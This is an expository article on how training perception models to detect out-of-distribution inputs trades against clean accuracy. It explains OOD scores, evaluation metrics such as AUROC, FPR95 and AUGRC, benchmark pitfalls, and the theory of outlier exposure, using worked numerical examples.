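# The trade-off between clean accuracy and sensitivity to out-of-distribution inputs in perception models

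## What is being traded against what?

A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into labels. An image classifier labels a whole picture, and a semantic segmenter labels every pixel. Both choose from a fixed list of classes, and a standard model picks one even when the input belongs to none of them. Developers therefore try to make these models respond differently to inputs unlike their training data. Some methods retrain the model, which can make it worse on ordinary images. It may mislabel more of them, give the right labels with less confidence, or become less robust to slight noise. Researchers measure these losses and look for designs that keep them small.

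A segmenter in a driving system might sort every pixel of the camera image into one of 19 street classes, such as road, car and person. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses the same number of classes. If the segmenter was trained only on clear-weather images, both a crate lying in the lane and a car driving ahead in fog would differ from its training data. None of the 19 labels fits the crate, so any label the network gives it is wrong. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that the model should make no class prediction for such inputs. The system should instead flag those pixels as unfamiliar. It should still label the car in fog as a car, because fog doesn't change its class.

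### Unfamiliar content and unfamiliar conditions

In-distribution (ID) data, or normal data, come from the same distribution as the training data, which here means clear-weather street scenes containing only the 19 classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other distribution. The crate and the foggy car are both OOD. The crate is an example of semantic shift because it belongs to none of the model's classes, while the foggy car is an example of covariate shift because its class is known but the conditions are new.

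P(X) is the distribution of images, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of the correct label given an image. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Fog, for example, changes which images are common but not the correct label for a given image. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, treat semantic shift as a change in the set of labels, such as the addition of a category absent from training. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) makes the same distinction using image features. A semantic feature and a covariate feature together determine the image, and the label depends only on the semantic feature.

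Whether a difference in the input counts as a change of conditions or of content depends on the list of classes. ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs, includes labels such as beach and snow, which are only background in other datasets. For the 19-class segmenter, snow on the road is a change of conditions, but it would count as content if a twentieth class were added for snow-covered ground.

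Fog can harm a model's performance even though it doesn't change the right answer. In *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), a segmentation model trained only on clear-weather images reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU, the standard accuracy measure for segmentation) of 34.6% on real foggy scenes. Adapting the model with synthetic and real fog images raised its mIoU to 46.8%.

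Researchers also study these problems under the names anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) found that the methods have much in common but the testing protocols differ. For a model with several classes, open-set recognition and OOD detection both require the model to classify known inputs correctly and detect the rest.

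### From logits to a score

For each pixel, the segmenter computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability and becomes the pixel's label.

Suppose a model with three classes gives one pixel logits of 5 for car, 2 for road and 1 for person. The exponentials of these logits are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of car, 148.4 divided by 158.5, or 0.936. The energy score is minus the natural logarithm of the same sum, or −5.07.

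Either number can serve as an OOD score, a single value per input that measures how unfamiliar the input looks. A low MSP points to an unfamiliar input, and so does a high energy. A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the developers set the energy threshold at −3, this pixel passes as normal, because −5.07 lies below it. (Some papers flip the sign of the energy so that normal inputs score higher. The decisions come out the same.)

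The two scores react differently when the logits change:

| Logits (car, road, person) | Label | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | car | 0.936 | −5.07 |
| 1, −2, −3 | car | 0.936 | −1.07 |
| 2.5, 1, 0.5 | car | 0.736 | −2.81 |

Subtracting 4 from every logit does not change the MSP, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy rises by 4 and crosses the threshold. Halving the logits changes both scores.

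Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a simple detector but warned against reading it directly as a measure of confidence. In their tests, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. Unfamiliar inputs still tended to get lower values than correctly classified ones, which makes the MSP useful for detection because a detector only has to rank inputs.

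The information that the MSP discards can matter in practice. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photographed house number, while the energies were much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. The logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. On normal images the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two partly cancel. Liu and colleagues then compared the scores on six sets of unfamiliar images, using thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. On average, 51% of the unfamiliar images were accepted with the MSP and 33% with the energy. However, a measure that does not depend on the threshold favoured the MSP on textures and house numbers.

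### Scoring a finished model or retraining it

MSP and energy, in the plain form compared so far, are post-hoc detectors, which compute an OOD score from a trained model without changing its weights. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered ID test inputs that the model labels correctly before any rejection. It cannot change, because adding the detector leaves the logits, and therefore the predicted labels, the same.

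Some post-hoc methods alter activations inside the network, which can change the predicted labels. ReAct clips abnormal activations, ASH prunes and rescales activations, and SCALE reshapes them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) counts all three as post-hoc because they leave the weights unchanged. The labels are certain to stay the same only if the system takes them from the unmodified computation and uses the altered activations just for the out-of-distribution score.

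Training for sensitivity usually relies on auxiliary outliers, which are images outside the model's classes that serve as examples of the unfamiliar. Outlier exposure (OE) adds a loss that favours uncertain outputs on these images. Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the model with a loss on the energy itself, which penalises normal images with energy above one margin and outliers with energy below another. Every image passes through the same weights, so a change that helps the model detect unfamiliar objects, such as crates, can also alter its logits for familiar ones, such as cars.

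### Four costs that need not come together

Making a model more sensitive to out-of-distribution inputs can worsen its behavior on normal data in four ways. The model may give more wrong labels. It may give the same labels with different confidence. Its outputs may vary more with small or irrelevant changes in the input, including from one video frame to the next. The detector may also reject normal inputs, so that, for example, a correct label for an ordinary car never reaches the rest of the system.

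In the table above, halving the logits lowers the MSP from 0.936 to 0.736 without changing the top label, car. A driving system that slows down whenever confidence drops below 0.8 will now slow down for that car, even though the number of wrong labels hasn't changed. Hendrycks and Gimpel use the MSP for two separate tasks, detecting OOD inputs and predicting the classifier's own mistakes on normal data. Clean accuracy doesn't measure whether retraining has made the MSP better or worse at the second task.

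Another reason accuracy doesn't measure stability is that accuracy is an average. Suppose ten cars appear in ten frames each, and two segmenters both get 90 of the 100 appearances right. The first misses the same car in all ten frames, while the second misses each car in one frame. Their accuracy is identical, but only the second produces flickering output for all ten cars.

A post-hoc detector can reject inputs without any change to the model, so clean accuracy stays the same, but it also rejects some normal inputs. Developers commonly set the detector's threshold on normal data so that it accepts 95% of that data, which means about 5% of normal inputs trigger false alarms.

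Experiments also show that training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can reduce its accuracy on noisy images while barely changing its accuracy on clean ones. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) started from a standard CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 96.11% of clean test images correctly, and 87.35% of the same images with added random noise. Four post-hoc scores share both figures because they leave the classifier's predictions unchanged. Training the network to give uncertain outputs on auxiliary outliers cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed as normal from 42% to under 7%. Clean accuracy was then 96.04%, but accuracy under noise fell to 72.57%. Noise therefore lowered accuracy by more than 23 points in the retrained network and by fewer than 9 in the original, a difference that a developer checking only clean accuracy would have missed.

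That result depends on the set-up. With a different set of auxiliary outliers, accuracy under noise was 80.51%, still a clear loss but a much smaller one. Clean accuracy can also fall. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 95.45% with standard training and 94.16% with OE, averaged over five runs.

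### What "robust" can mean

The word "robust" is confusing here because authors use it for three different properties. It can mean that a model stays accurate under covariate shift, which many papers call OOD generalisation. It can mean adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on inputs that someone has altered within a small bound to cause an error. It can also mean that a model detects unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues call a model robust when noise doesn't change its labels, whereas Krumpl and colleagues use "OOD robustness" for success at detection, so a network could be robust by one paper's definition but not the other's.

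*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* classifies adversarial examples as covariate shift, along with changes of domain and style. This makes sense formally because the correct label stays the same. But an attacker, unlike weather, picks the alteration that most reduces a particular network's accuracy, so good accuracy in fog is weak evidence of accuracy under attack.

Accuracy in fog or under attack requires a model's output to stay the same when the input changes, whereas detection requires the output to change. Gao and colleagues found this conflict in road-scene segmenters. Training for detection alone raised uncertainty on unknown objects and also on known objects under changed conditions, while training for generalisation alone tended to lower it on both. One of their test sets has 200 street scenes in bad weather or at night, with foreign objects added by an image generator. On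 this set, their standard segmenter reached an mIoU of 46.9% and wrongly flagged 55.5% of the normal pixels at the threshold that finds 95% of the foreign ones. PEBAL, a method that trains for detection, cut the false alarms to 14.4% but lowered the mIoU to 45.6%. Training for generalisation with colour changes and blur raised the mIoU to 48.6% but also raised the false alarms to 72.8%. This pattern is only a tendency, since a generalisation method named RobustNet improved both figures on a second, synthetic test set.

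Part of the problem is the cues that detectors use. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that methods meant to detect semantic shift relied mostly on covariate shift, and that a simple model of low-level image statistics could detect covariate shift almost perfectly. A detector that relies on covariate shift may do well on a benchmark whose unfamiliar images also differ in style, but on the road it could flag a familiar car because of fog.

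Whether that would be an error is debatable. Wang and colleagues discuss a vehicle whose perception system learned to recognise cars by day. They expect it to perform worse at night, even though the categories may be familiar, and they want a detector for that condition too. The system can give this warning and still label correctly if it keeps the pixels labelled as car and reports poor visibility in a separate signal. Warning and correct labelling conflict when a flag replaces the label, or when a single number such as the MSP has to indicate both an unknown object and a known one in bad weather.

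## How are the two sides measured?

Researchers usually report one number for how well a model labels normal data and another for how well its OOD score separates unfamiliar inputs from normal ones. For an image classifier, the first is clean accuracy, which is 94% if the model labels 9,400 of 10,000 normal test images correctly.

The share of correctly labelled pixels is a poor measure for a segmenter because a few large classes fill most of the picture. Suppose 90 of 100 pixels show road and 10 show a person, and the segmenter labels all 100 as road. It gets 90% of the pixels right but misses the person entirely. Intersection over union (IoU) scores each class separately, dividing the number of pixels that belong to the class in both the prediction and the truth by the number that belong to it in either. Road gets 90/100, or 90%, and person gets 0/10, or 0%, so the mean (mIoU) is 45%. The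 mean counts every class equally, but a large loss on one class can still barely change it. With 19 classes, a loss of 10 points on persons alone lowers the mIoU by only about half a point.

### AUROC and average precision

Suppose two detectors each score five normal and five OOD images, using every score from 1 to 10 once. Higher scores mean more anomalous.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
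|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |
| Detector B | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD |

AUROC is the share of ID–OOD pairs in which the OOD image has the higher score. Detector A gets three of the 25 pairs wrong because it gives one ID image a score of 8, above the OOD images at 5, 6 and 7. Detector B also gets three wrong because it gives one OOD image a score of 3, below the ID images at 4, 5 and 6. Both have an AUROC of 22/25, or 0.88. Random scores would give about 0.5.

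AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every normal image scored 0.50 and every OOD image 0.51, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet a small drift in the scores could push normal images over the threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises the field for paying so little attention to the threshold and proposes a measure that penalises poor separation between the two groups.

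Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve. To compute it, one ranks the images from most to least anomalous, records at each OOD image the share of images so far that are OOD, and averages these shares. For detector A the shares are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which average 0.877. Detector B reaches 0.925 because its four most anomalous images are all OOD. Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on the ratio of normal to OOD images. If there were ten normal images at each normal score instead of one, detector A's average precision would fall to 0.57 while its AUROC stayed at 0.88. Average precision also depends on which group counts as positive, so *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes AUPR-In from AUPR-Out.

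### FPR95 is one name for two error rates

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that finds 95% of the positives. With only five positives, finding 95% means finding all five.

If OOD images are the positives, detector A needs a threshold of 5 to catch them all. At that threshold it also flags one of the five normal images, the one scoring 8, so its FPR95 is 20%. Detector B needs a threshold of 3 and flags three normal images, so its FPR95 is 60%. If ID images are the positives, the threshold must let every normal image through. Detector A then accepts everything up to 8, including three OOD images, while detector B accepts everything up to 6, including one OOD image.

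| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| FPR95, OOD as positives (normal images flagged) | 20% | 60% |
| FPR95, ID as positives (OOD images accepted) | 60% | 20% |

Lower is better in both FPR95 rows, so which detector scores better depends on whether ID or OOD images count as positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, counts ID images as positives, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts OOD images as positives. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) gives the two versions separate names and notes that papers switch between them without explanation, even when they cite one another.

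The confusion can occur even within one paper. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang and colleagues state that ID samples are the negatives, but their formula for FPR95 counts OOD images that pass as normal. Together, these would give every detector an FPR95 of 5%, because a threshold that detects 95% of OOD images misses the other 5%. Their results make sense only if the threshold accepts 95% of normal images.

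The convention also determines whether FPR95 measures errors on normal data. If ID images are the positives, the false-alarm rate on normal data is fixed at 5%, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts. If OOD images are the positives, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate on normal data. Liu and colleagues' percentages for MSP and energy are shares of unfamiliar images accepted, whereas Gao and colleagues' percentages for road scenes are shares of normal pixels flagged, so comparing the two sets would be meaningless.

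### What rejection does to accuracy

Suppose we now add a detector to the classifier that has 94% clean accuracy. At its threshold, the detector rejects 500 of the 10,000 normal images, and the classifier had labeled 300 of those correctly.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 9,100 | 300 | 9,400 |
| Wrong label | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

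Accuracy on the accepted images rises to 95.8% (9,100/9,500). But the system now accepts and correctly labels only 91% of all normal images, down from 94%. A paper could truthfully report any of these three percentages. Reporting 95.8% makes the detector seem to improve the classifier, although it corrects no labels.

Putting clean accuracy and AUROC in separate columns does not solve this problem, because the AUROC between normal and OOD images treats all normal images alike. Both columns would stay the same if the detector rejected 500 correctly labelled images instead of the mixture above, but accuracy on accepted images would be 8,900/9,500, or 93.7%. Krumpl and colleagues show this difference by splitting the AUROC into three comparisons: correctly labelled images against OOD images, wrongly labelled images against OOD images, and correctly labelled against wrongly labelled images.

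*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* also reports a joint figure, the correct classification rate at a fixed false-positive rate. It sets the threshold so that a chosen share of OOD images is accepted, then measures the share of normal images that are both accepted and correctly labelled. This is the same kind of quantity as the 91% above, measured at a stated level of detection.

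Failure prediction, the use of confidence to spot a model's own mistakes on normal data, has a further problem. It is usually measured by failure AUROC, the probability that a random correct output has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that a method can raise this number by making the classifier worse, because retraining changes which outputs are wrong. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and has a failure AUROC of 0.80. Retraining then turns ten typical correct outputs into errors and gives them lower confidence than any remaining correct output. The failure AUROC is still 0.80 for the ten old errors and is 1 for the ten new ones, so overall it rises to 0.90, while accuracy falls to 80%. A reader can't tell from these two numbers alone how to weigh the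 gain against the loss.

### Risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. In the 10,000-image example, coverage is 95% and selective risk is 400/9,500, or 4.2%. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. At full coverage, selective risk equals the model's ordinary error rate. A useful confidence score keeps selective risk low until coverage is high, and a more accurate classifier lowers the risk at full coverage.

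Jaeger and colleagues propose the area under this curve (AURC) as the main measure because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks the errors. Their example is ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra network branch to estimate the probability of the true class. In its original publication, ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a baseline that averages softmax outputs over many runs with randomly disabled units. But disabling units also made the baseline's classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better AURC on both datasets, at 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 and 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 (values are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better).

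When the test includes OOD images, any label the classifier gives them is an error. The standard OOD protocol and AURC differ in how they treat normal images that the classifier gets wrong. The standard protocol rewards a detector for accepting these images, although a system trying to avoid errors should reject them. AURC rewards rejecting them, which would mix failure prediction into a test meant for new classes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore remove misclassified normal images when they evaluate new-class shifts.

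Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, later found a flaw in AURC (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024). At low coverage, selective risk divides by a small number of accepted images, so a single confident error can dominate the area under the curve. They replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all inputs, and call the area under the new curve AUGRC. In the 10,000-image example, generalized risk is 400/10,000, or 4%.

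The effect is easy to see with ten images of which one has a wrong label. Averaging each risk over the ten possible coverage levels gives:

| Confidence rank of the wrong label | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 10th (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the error from first place to fifth cuts the AURC by 71% but the AUGRC by only 40%. The AUGRC falls by the same amount with each step the error moves down the ranking.

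AUGRC also has a simple relation to the two columns it replaces. If *a* is accuracy and *F* is the failure AUROC, then

AUGRC = (1 − *F*) · *a* · (1 − *a*) + ½ (1 − *a*)²

AUGRC equals half the probability that, of two randomly drawn images, the model mislabels both, or mislabels only one and is more confident about that one. Improving either accuracy or ranking always lowers AUGRC. In the example where retraining raised the failure AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 and cut accuracy from 90% to 80%, AUGRC rises from 0.023 to 0.036, so the retrained model is worse overall.

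The correction also changes results on real data. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one score got a better AURC than another even though its classifier was less accurate and its ranking was worse. A few high-confidence errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images caused this, so AURC was partly measuring labelling mistakes.

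A deployed system runs at one threshold, so neither area describes its performance. To evaluate such a system, Traub and colleagues recommend reporting selective risk at a stated coverage. They also suggest restricting AUGRC to part of the curve when some coverage levels are irrelevant. The choice of threshold depends on how rare anomalies are and how serious each kind of error is.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

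Even with agreed measures, results are hard to compare if the test images differ from paper to paper. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent pattern in the datasets used. Some researchers also trained or tuned their methods on the OOD images they later used for testing. *OpenOOD v1.5* sets standard datasets and keeps the images used for training and tuning separate from those used for testing.

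The benchmark uses four sets of normal data, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 1,000-class ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of it. Each comes with near-OOD and far-OOD test images. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. ImageNet's classes are too varied to group test images by content, so its near and far groups are based on how well detectors performed on each dataset.

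Methods that train on outliers must use a prescribed set. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the designers took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597. Validation images come from another 20 classes that do not appear among the test anomalies. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), some training outliers belonged to the same classes as the test anomalies, which turns detection into ordinary supervised classification of classes the model has already seen.

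The protocol reports clean accuracy alongside near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC. Except on ImageNet-1K, each figure is the average of three training runs, whereas the first version used one. A separate full-spectrum test adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes and counts them as in-distribution, so a detector scores lower if it flags an image only because it is blurred.

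The benchmark still reports accuracy and AUROC separately, so it doesn't show how many correctly labelled images a detector would reject. However, it controls the data and training, which makes both results more trustworthy.

### When "no loss of accuracy" is weak evidence

Many papers claim that their training method improves detection without reducing clean accuracy. The reliability of this claim depends partly on the number of training runs, because random starting weights and image order make accuracy vary between runs of the same method. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, standard training on CIFAR-10 reached 95.06% with a standard deviation of 0.30 points over three runs, and outlier exposure reached 94.63% with a standard deviation of 0.26. The gap of 0.43 points is about 39 of the 9,000 test images. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of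 1.1. These runs therefore can't establish whether outlier exposure reduces accuracy, and a loss of a full point remains possible. A comparison with one run per method could easily have shown no difference or a gain.

An undertrained baseline can also hide a loss in accuracy. Training recipes affect both sides of the trade-off, even when they weren't designed for detection. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix, an augmentation method that blends altered copies of the training images, raised accuracy from 76.18% to 77.63% and, with the post-hoc detector ASH, raised near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%. If a new method used AugMix and its baseline did not, the augmentation could hide an accuracy loss of more than a point, and the new method could get credit for AugMix's effect on detection. Extra training time could have a similar effect. For ImageNet-1K, when a training method had no official checkpoint,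 Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a downloaded network for 30 more epochs, but they did not give the standard network this extra training. A small accuracy gain over the standard network is therefore difficult to interpret.

Rounding errors can also make a baseline look worse than it is. Jaeger and colleagues found that the softmax rounds very confident outputs to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the failure AUROC of the MSP was 94.90% with 64-bit numbers but 85.85% with the usual 32-bit numbers. A new score that avoids the softmax would appear about nine points better because of rounding alone.

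Researchers can also protect accuracy by adjusting the weight of the outlier loss, usually written λ. At λ = 0, the method changes neither accuracy nor detection. Raising λ usually makes the model react more strongly to outliers and reduces the influence of the classification loss. If researchers pick the largest λ that leaves validation accuracy intact, they have built the absence of accuracy loss into the experiment. The useful results are then how well the model detects outliers at that λ and how quickly accuracy falls at higher values.

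Test anomalies that resemble the training outliers make the trade-off look smaller than it would be on unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.27% with MSP to 88.30%, the best result of any method in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Its far-OOD AUROC was 81.41%, below the 82.40% of a post-hoc nearest-neighbour score that uses no outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD success to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The outliers shared no classes with Tiny ImageNet, so separating classes, though necessary, doesn't guarantee that test anomalies differ much from the training outliers.

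### What a fair comparison needs

The standard and the retrained model should share the architecture, normal training images, augmentation and number of updates, so that the outlier training is the only difference. Researchers should train each model several times and report the spread and the largest accuracy loss consistent with the results. A curve of accuracy against detection over several values of the outlier-loss weight λ is more informative than a single point. Researchers should tune on anomalies from classes that appear in neither the training outliers nor the test set, and test on some anomalies that look unlike the training outliers.

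Retraining can shift all the scores, so the same numerical threshold may reject 5% of normal images in one model and 20% in the other. Setting each model's threshold to accept the same share of held-out normal images (the same coverage) avoids this. At that coverage, the comparison should give the share of normal images that are both accepted and correctly classified, the error rate among accepted images, and the share of OOD images that pass. AUGRC can summarise performance across other thresholds. Clean accuracy before rejection should also be reported, because it shows whether the predicted labels have changed. Calibration error, label flips between video frames and accuracy under noise need separate measurements, ideally on the same trained networks.

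When many methods differ only slightly, they should be compared with a statistical test rather than by picking the best score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranks detectors by AURC and AUGRC across many datasets and training set-ups, then reports groups of detectors that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one. A developer can choose within such a group by clean accuracy or the computation required.

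## Why can training on outliers disturb the normal classes?

Training on outliers trains the same weights to reduce two loss terms, one for labelling normal images and one for reacting to outliers. In theory, this need not reduce accuracy, because a model with unlimited data and capacity could minimize the second term without changing how it labels normal images. Real networks sometimes lose accuracy anyway, so the cause must be something the theory leaves out.

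### Three training objectives

Suppose a model has K classes and gives class k the probability q_k(x) for an image x. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy, −log q_y(x), where y is the correct label. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a term for outliers:

average over normal images of −log q_y(x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_k log q_k(x)

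The added term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's output. For an outlier with outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it equals 1.42. Its minimum is 1.10, when all three outputs are 1/3. For most image experiments, Hendrycks and his co-authors fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten epochs with λ = 0.5. They chose λ so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible.

The energy-margin loss of Liu and colleagues has no uniform target. It adds this term to the cross-entropy on normal images:

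λ · [average over normal images of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²]

E(x) is the energy, and the margin m_in must lie below m_out. With margins of −23 and −5, a normal image with energy −20 adds 3² = 9 to the bracket, and so does an outlier with energy −8. Images beyond their margin add nothing. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1. (Their paper seems to print the candidate margins the wrong way round, with m_in between −3 and −7 and m_out between −15 and −27. Those values would not force any gap between the two groups.)

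A developer can also add an output for "unknown" and give every outlier that label. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, adds this as a sixth output to a classifier and uses its probability as the OOD score. The paper treats the result as a rough upper bound on detection, since developers rarely know and label the relevant outliers in advance. The classifier can also label a normal image "unknown", so measured accuracy depends on whether researchers pick the top class from all the outputs or only from the known classes.

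### What an ideal learner would do

Imagine a model that knows the true probabilities and can choose its output for each image separately. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of image x among normal images and outliers, and let p(k|x) be the probability that a normal image x belongs to class k. The image then contributes this much to the outlier exposure loss:

−Σ_k [p_in(x) p(k|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] · log q_k(x)

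Call the bracket a_k. The outputs must add up to 1, so the model can only raise one by lowering another. At the minimum, no such exchange reduces the loss any further, which requires a_k/q_k to be the same for every class. The best output q_k is therefore proportional to a_k. Dividing by the sum of the a_k gives

q_k(x) = w · p(k|x) + (1 − w)/K, where w = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ p_out(x))

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9 for car and 0.05 each for road and person, the two densities are equal and λ = 0.5. Then w is 2/3, and the best outputs are about 0.71 for car and 0.14 each for road and person. The difference between any two classes is multiplied by w, which keeps its sign. Car therefore remains the top class wherever normal images occur at all, so an ideal learner becomes less confident without losing accuracy.

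Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove this formula in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and derive the optimum for the other two objectives. With an extra class, the ideal outputs are w · p(k|x) for the known classes and 1 − w for "unknown", or 0.60, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.33 in the example. The known classes again keep the same order, but "unknown" can have the highest output where outliers are common.

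In theory, the energy-margin loss doesn't even reduce the model's confidence. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax, so an ideal model can minimize the two terms of the loss independently. It keeps the true class probabilities, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and places the energy between the two margins, closer to m_in the more likely the image is to be normal.

The guarantee for outlier exposure depends on the uniform target. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the target for outliers could instead match the class frequencies when some classes are much more common than others, although the uniform target worked well enough on their data. Suppose two classes make up 90% and 10% of the normal images, and the true probabilities for one image are 0.4 for the common class and 0.6 for the rare one. If the target matches the class frequencies and w = 2/3, the best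 outputs become 0.57 and 0.43. The label changes to the common class, so even an ideal learner would mislabel some images of the rare class.

Outlier exposure can also harm detection on normal data without changing any label. Bitterwolf and his co-authors imagine a model that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same everywhere, so the correct output for that side is uniform across countries. Outlier exposure trains the model to give the same uniform output for poker chips. A perfect model would therefore give the common side of a coin and a poker chip the same MSP, and any threshold would accept both or reject both. An extra class for outliers avoids this because its output can be near 0 for the coin and near 1 for the chip.

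### Where real networks depart from the ideal

In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the energy loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.16% to 73.47%, even though its optimum is milder than that of outlier exposure, which left accuracy at 77.19%. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the energy model was a standard network fine-tuned for ten epochs, while the outlier exposure model trained on outliers from the start. Still, the optimum alone clearly doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their formulas describe a limit that training may approach infinitely slowly. Actual drops in accuracy must come from finite data, limited capacity, features shared between the two tasks, or the optimisation itself.

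Training on finite data leaves errors in the outputs, and a smaller gap between classes makes those errors more likely to change the label. If the car image above is 100 times as common among the outliers as among normal images, w falls to about 0.02 and the best outputs are 0.344, 0.328 and 0.328. Errors of 0.01 in opposite directions in the first two outputs can then change the label. Without outlier training, the gap would be 0.85 and the same errors would not change it.

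Collections of outliers scraped from the web are also likely to contain some normal images. For the ideal learner, a few cars among the outliers only lower w. In actual training, the size of each gradient matters too. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) found that normal images in the outlier set produce larger gradients towards the uniform distribution than real outliers do. This happens because the network is already confident about the normal images. In that paper's experiments, outlier exposure detected outliers poorly when normal images made up a large part of the outlier set.

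Limited capacity can cost accuracy even with perfect data and perfect optimisation. Take a model with two classes and a single feature z, whose logit difference must be a straight line in z. All images of class A lie at z = −1, all images of class B at z = 1, and all outliers at z = 3. The classes are equally common. Minimising the outlier exposure loss exactly gives:

| λ | Probability of A at z = −1 | Probability of B at z = 1 | Probability of B for outliers at z = 3 |
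|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

An ideal model would classify both classes with certainty and give the outliers a probability of 0.5. A straight line can't do that, because it must keep rising beyond class B. To lower its confidence at z = 3, it has to flatten and move the boundary towards the outliers. Above λ = 0.5, the boundary passes class B, and the model mislabels every image of that class. A deep network is far less constrained because it can bend its decision boundary and learn new features, but its capacity is also finite.

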